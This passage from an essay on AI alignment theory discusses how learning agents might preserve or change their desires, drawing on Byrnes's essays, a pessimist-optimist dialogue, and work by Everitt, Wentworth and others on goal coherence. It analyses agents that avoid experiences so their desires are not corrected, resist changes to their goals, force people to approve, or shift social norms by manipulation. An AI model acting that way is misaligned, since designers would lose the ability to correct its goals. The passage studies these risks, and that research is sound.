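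An agent can also preserve a desire by controlling what it learns. One reward function can produce contradictory desires, such as wanting candy and wanting to be healthy, and new rewards keep changing how strong each desire is. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) gives the example of avoiding cigarettes because one does not want to become addicted, and calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. The agent avoids situations that the reward function might score highly because it does not want the desires it would acquire there.

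Suppose an agent values finishing its project at 10 and predicts that a certain experience would make it abandon the project for an activity it currently values at 1. Having the experience then scores about 1, and avoiding it scores 10. The scores are the same even if the activity would earn a reward of 20, because the agent evaluates plans using its current value function. It therefore avoids the experience, and the learning algorithm never updates on the reward of 20.

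An artificial agent might have more direct ways than a person to control how its desires change. Byrnes suggests it could change its own learning rate, build a successor with different learning code, or inspect each change to its desires before accepting it. He expects agents that care about the distant future to resist changes to their desires by default. For example, a man leading a long campaign for nuclear disarmament would refuse a drug that made him content with the world as it is. But Byrnes does not think resistance is inevitable, since people also have desires that lead them to accept or even welcome changes in what they want.

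Whether this resistance is dangerous depends on which desires the agent protects. Avoiding certain experiences can keep the desires its designers intended intact, but it can also prevent them from correcting desires they didn't intend. TD-MPC2 fails to visit states that would correct its value estimates, but only as a side effect of how it plans. Byrnes's essay reports no experiment in which an agent avoided such states to protect a goal.

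Designers face a similar choice about how long to let rewards shape an agent's desires. Byrnes argues that fitting the desires too closely to the reward function leads the agent to exploit the function's mistakes. For example, if human approval earns reward, the agent may force people to approve. Stopping the process earlier avoids some of this exploitation but leaves the agent with whatever desires it has at that point, which may depend on the order of its experiences or on chance.

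Byrnes is more worried about another danger of stopping early. A desire for "human flourishing" rests on a loose collection of associations, which may no longer agree when the agent considers a world unlike any it has seen. A person can imagine the new situation and use her social instincts to judge it, but an agent without such instincts has only the old concept, which it may extend in ways people would find absurd.

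Byrnes sees more promise in pausing the updates selectively. In his account of compassion, the brain learns to recognise other people's feelings when those people are present and stops updating that knowledge when they are absent. People therefore do not learn to stop caring about absent friends just because harming them brings no punishment. He does not offer a general rule for which updates an artificial agent should pause.

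### Desires about outcomes and desires about conduct

The hungover drinker's two motives differ mainly in their time horizon. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers a related conflict between desires about how the world should turn out and desires about how to behave. Byrnes imagines giving an agent two of the rewards that he thinks shape human social life. One comes from other people's happiness and leads mostly to desires about outcomes. The other comes from other people's approval and can lead to pride in being honest or helpful.

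An agent with only the first might decide to keep everyone permanently drugged and happy. The second should restrain the agent. Byrnes writes a dialogue in which a pessimist and an optimist debate whether that restraint would last.

The pessimist expects the agent's desire about outcomes to undermine its desire to behave well. An agent that wants to maximise pleasure but also to follow social norms might gradually shift the norms until they permit what it wanted to do. The optimist replies that a desire to behave well need not be short-sighted. An agent that takes pride in respecting people would notice that it was manipulating their culture and would object to that too. The pessimist points out that human norms have drifted a long way without anybody planning it. The optimist answers that this happened because no single mind directs human culture, whereas one very capable agent could foresee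 the drift.

The pessimist then accuses the optimist of inconsistency. Desires about conduct are supposed to be safe because they do not aim at outcomes, yet the optimist now wants them to take account of the distant future. The optimist replies that an agent can care about its life as a whole, including both how it acts now and what it helps to bring about. The pessimist objects that these two concerns will still sometimes require different actions, and nothing guarantees that concern for the future will be strong enough to prevail when they do.

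The optimist also argues that at some intermediate strength, the first reward should matter without overwhelming everything else. If the reward is extremely strong, the agent pursues pleasure ruthlessly, and if it is extremely weak, it has no effect. The pessimist accepts this but notes that nobody knows the right strength.

This argument is weaker if one desire can erode the other. Suppose that at each step, 1% of the weaker desire's strength passes to the stronger one. A split of 51 to 49 becomes roughly 82 to 18 after 100 steps. Only an exactly equal split lasts, and no designer could set one that precisely. A wider range of settings would work if, as the optimist claimed, the desire about conduct also led the agent to reject plans that would weaken that desire. The disagreement therefore depends on whether training can produce a desire about conduct that also covers how the agent treats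 its own motives.

In another part of the dialogue, the pessimist and the optimist debate whether good conduct depends on the fear of getting caught. The pessimist observes that when Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines being found out, a threat that would not deter an agent far more powerful than the people around it. The optimist replies that Byrnes also worries about dishonesty when the other person would not mind, and that he happily annoys people by disagreeing when he is confident he is right. This looks more like pride in honesty than fear of disapproval.

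Byrnes concludes that some desires about conduct could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set them up correctly. He now rejects the pessimist's view that desires about outcomes must in principle override them, but he still regards this as a possible failure in practice. His evidence is mostly introspection and human examples, so the 2026 essay describes a possible design but does not show that it works.

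### Whether agents must become coherent

The idea that capable agents remove their own inconsistencies is older than Byrnes's essays. In 2016, Tom Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent able to rewrite its own goals has no reason to make a change that is harmful by its current goals, provided it judges the change by those goals and correctly predicts the effect on its later behaviour. An agent that judges the change by the goals it will have afterwards may adopt a goal that is trivially easy to satisfy.

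The theorem covers an agent that starts with one consistent goal. An agent that averages two discount factors disagrees with its later self, so the same kind of foresight gives it a reason to change. To make its later self carry out today's plan, it would have to weight the two value functions in proportion to 0.5ⁿ and 0.95ⁿ after n steps. The short-sighted one would have 4% of the weight after five steps and about 0.2% after ten, so the agent would become consistent by shifting nearly all the weight to the far-sighted one. This follows from the arithmetic, but only for an agent that can make the change and has no other desire that rules it out.

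Some divided agents have no single ranking of outcomes to preserve. In 2019 the AI safety researcher John Wentworth described agents that act like a committee in which each member has a veto. If one outcome is better for cleaning and another is better for the battery, the agent prefers neither and keeps what it has. Its preferences are incomplete, but it never accepts a swap that makes every member worse off. SPOWL partly works this way, because it keeps its policy's action whenever either critic rates the planned action worse.

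Wentworth and David Lorell argued in 2023 that such committees have a reason to give up their vetoes. Suppose the robot will receive one of two offers, each with a 50% chance. The first adds 5 to the cleaning goal and takes 1 from the battery goal, and the second does the reverse. With vetoes, the robot refuses both. If it commits beforehand to accepting whichever offer it receives, each goal gains 2 on average. That commitment has the same effect as giving the goals equal fixed weights, so the conflict becomes an ordinary trade-off.

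Elliott Thornley and Sami Petersen argue that an agent can keep incomplete preferences and still avoid a losing series of swaps, for instance by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down. The threat of exploitation therefore does not force an agent to become coherent. Whether the agent would still make the kind of agreement Wentworth and Lorell describe depends on whether it can predict the offers and bind itself to accept them. In that agreement neither goal suppresses the other, so an agent can become coherent without its long-term goal suppressing its short-term one.

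Few experiments have addressed these questions. Kurth-Nelson and Redish showed precommitment in simulated learners without a world model, while Fedus and colleagues and Samiei and colleagues did not test whether their agents would give up reward to remove a later option. Researchers could offer that choice to a planning agent that averages discount factors of 0.5 and 0.95. If removing the option worth 6 meant giving up 0.5 in reward, the agent should remove it when the choice was between 2 and 18 steps away, but not when it was closer or farther away. An agent that used only one of the discount factors should never remove it.
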